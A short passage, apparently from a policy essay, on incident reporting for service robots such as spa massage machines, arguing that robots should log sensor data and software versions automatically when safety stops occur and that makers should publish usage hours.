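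Longer forms have drawbacks. Busy staff leave fields blank, customers may not want a spa to keep images of their undressed backs, and makers fear that detailed reports will help people sue them. The Ohio reviewers' trouble with caging shows that even a simple description can leave out a lot. EU law will require some robots to record safety-related decisions for a year, but it doesn't clearly require the images that would explain them.

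The robot should therefore fill in as much of the form as it can. It could save the software version, the commanded and measured movement and the last few seconds of sensor data whenever someone presses the emergency stop, a force limit trips or a customer complains. Staff would add who was hurt and where. Makers would also have to regularly publish how many hours their robots were used, including periods when nobody was hurt, because incident forms can't supply that total.
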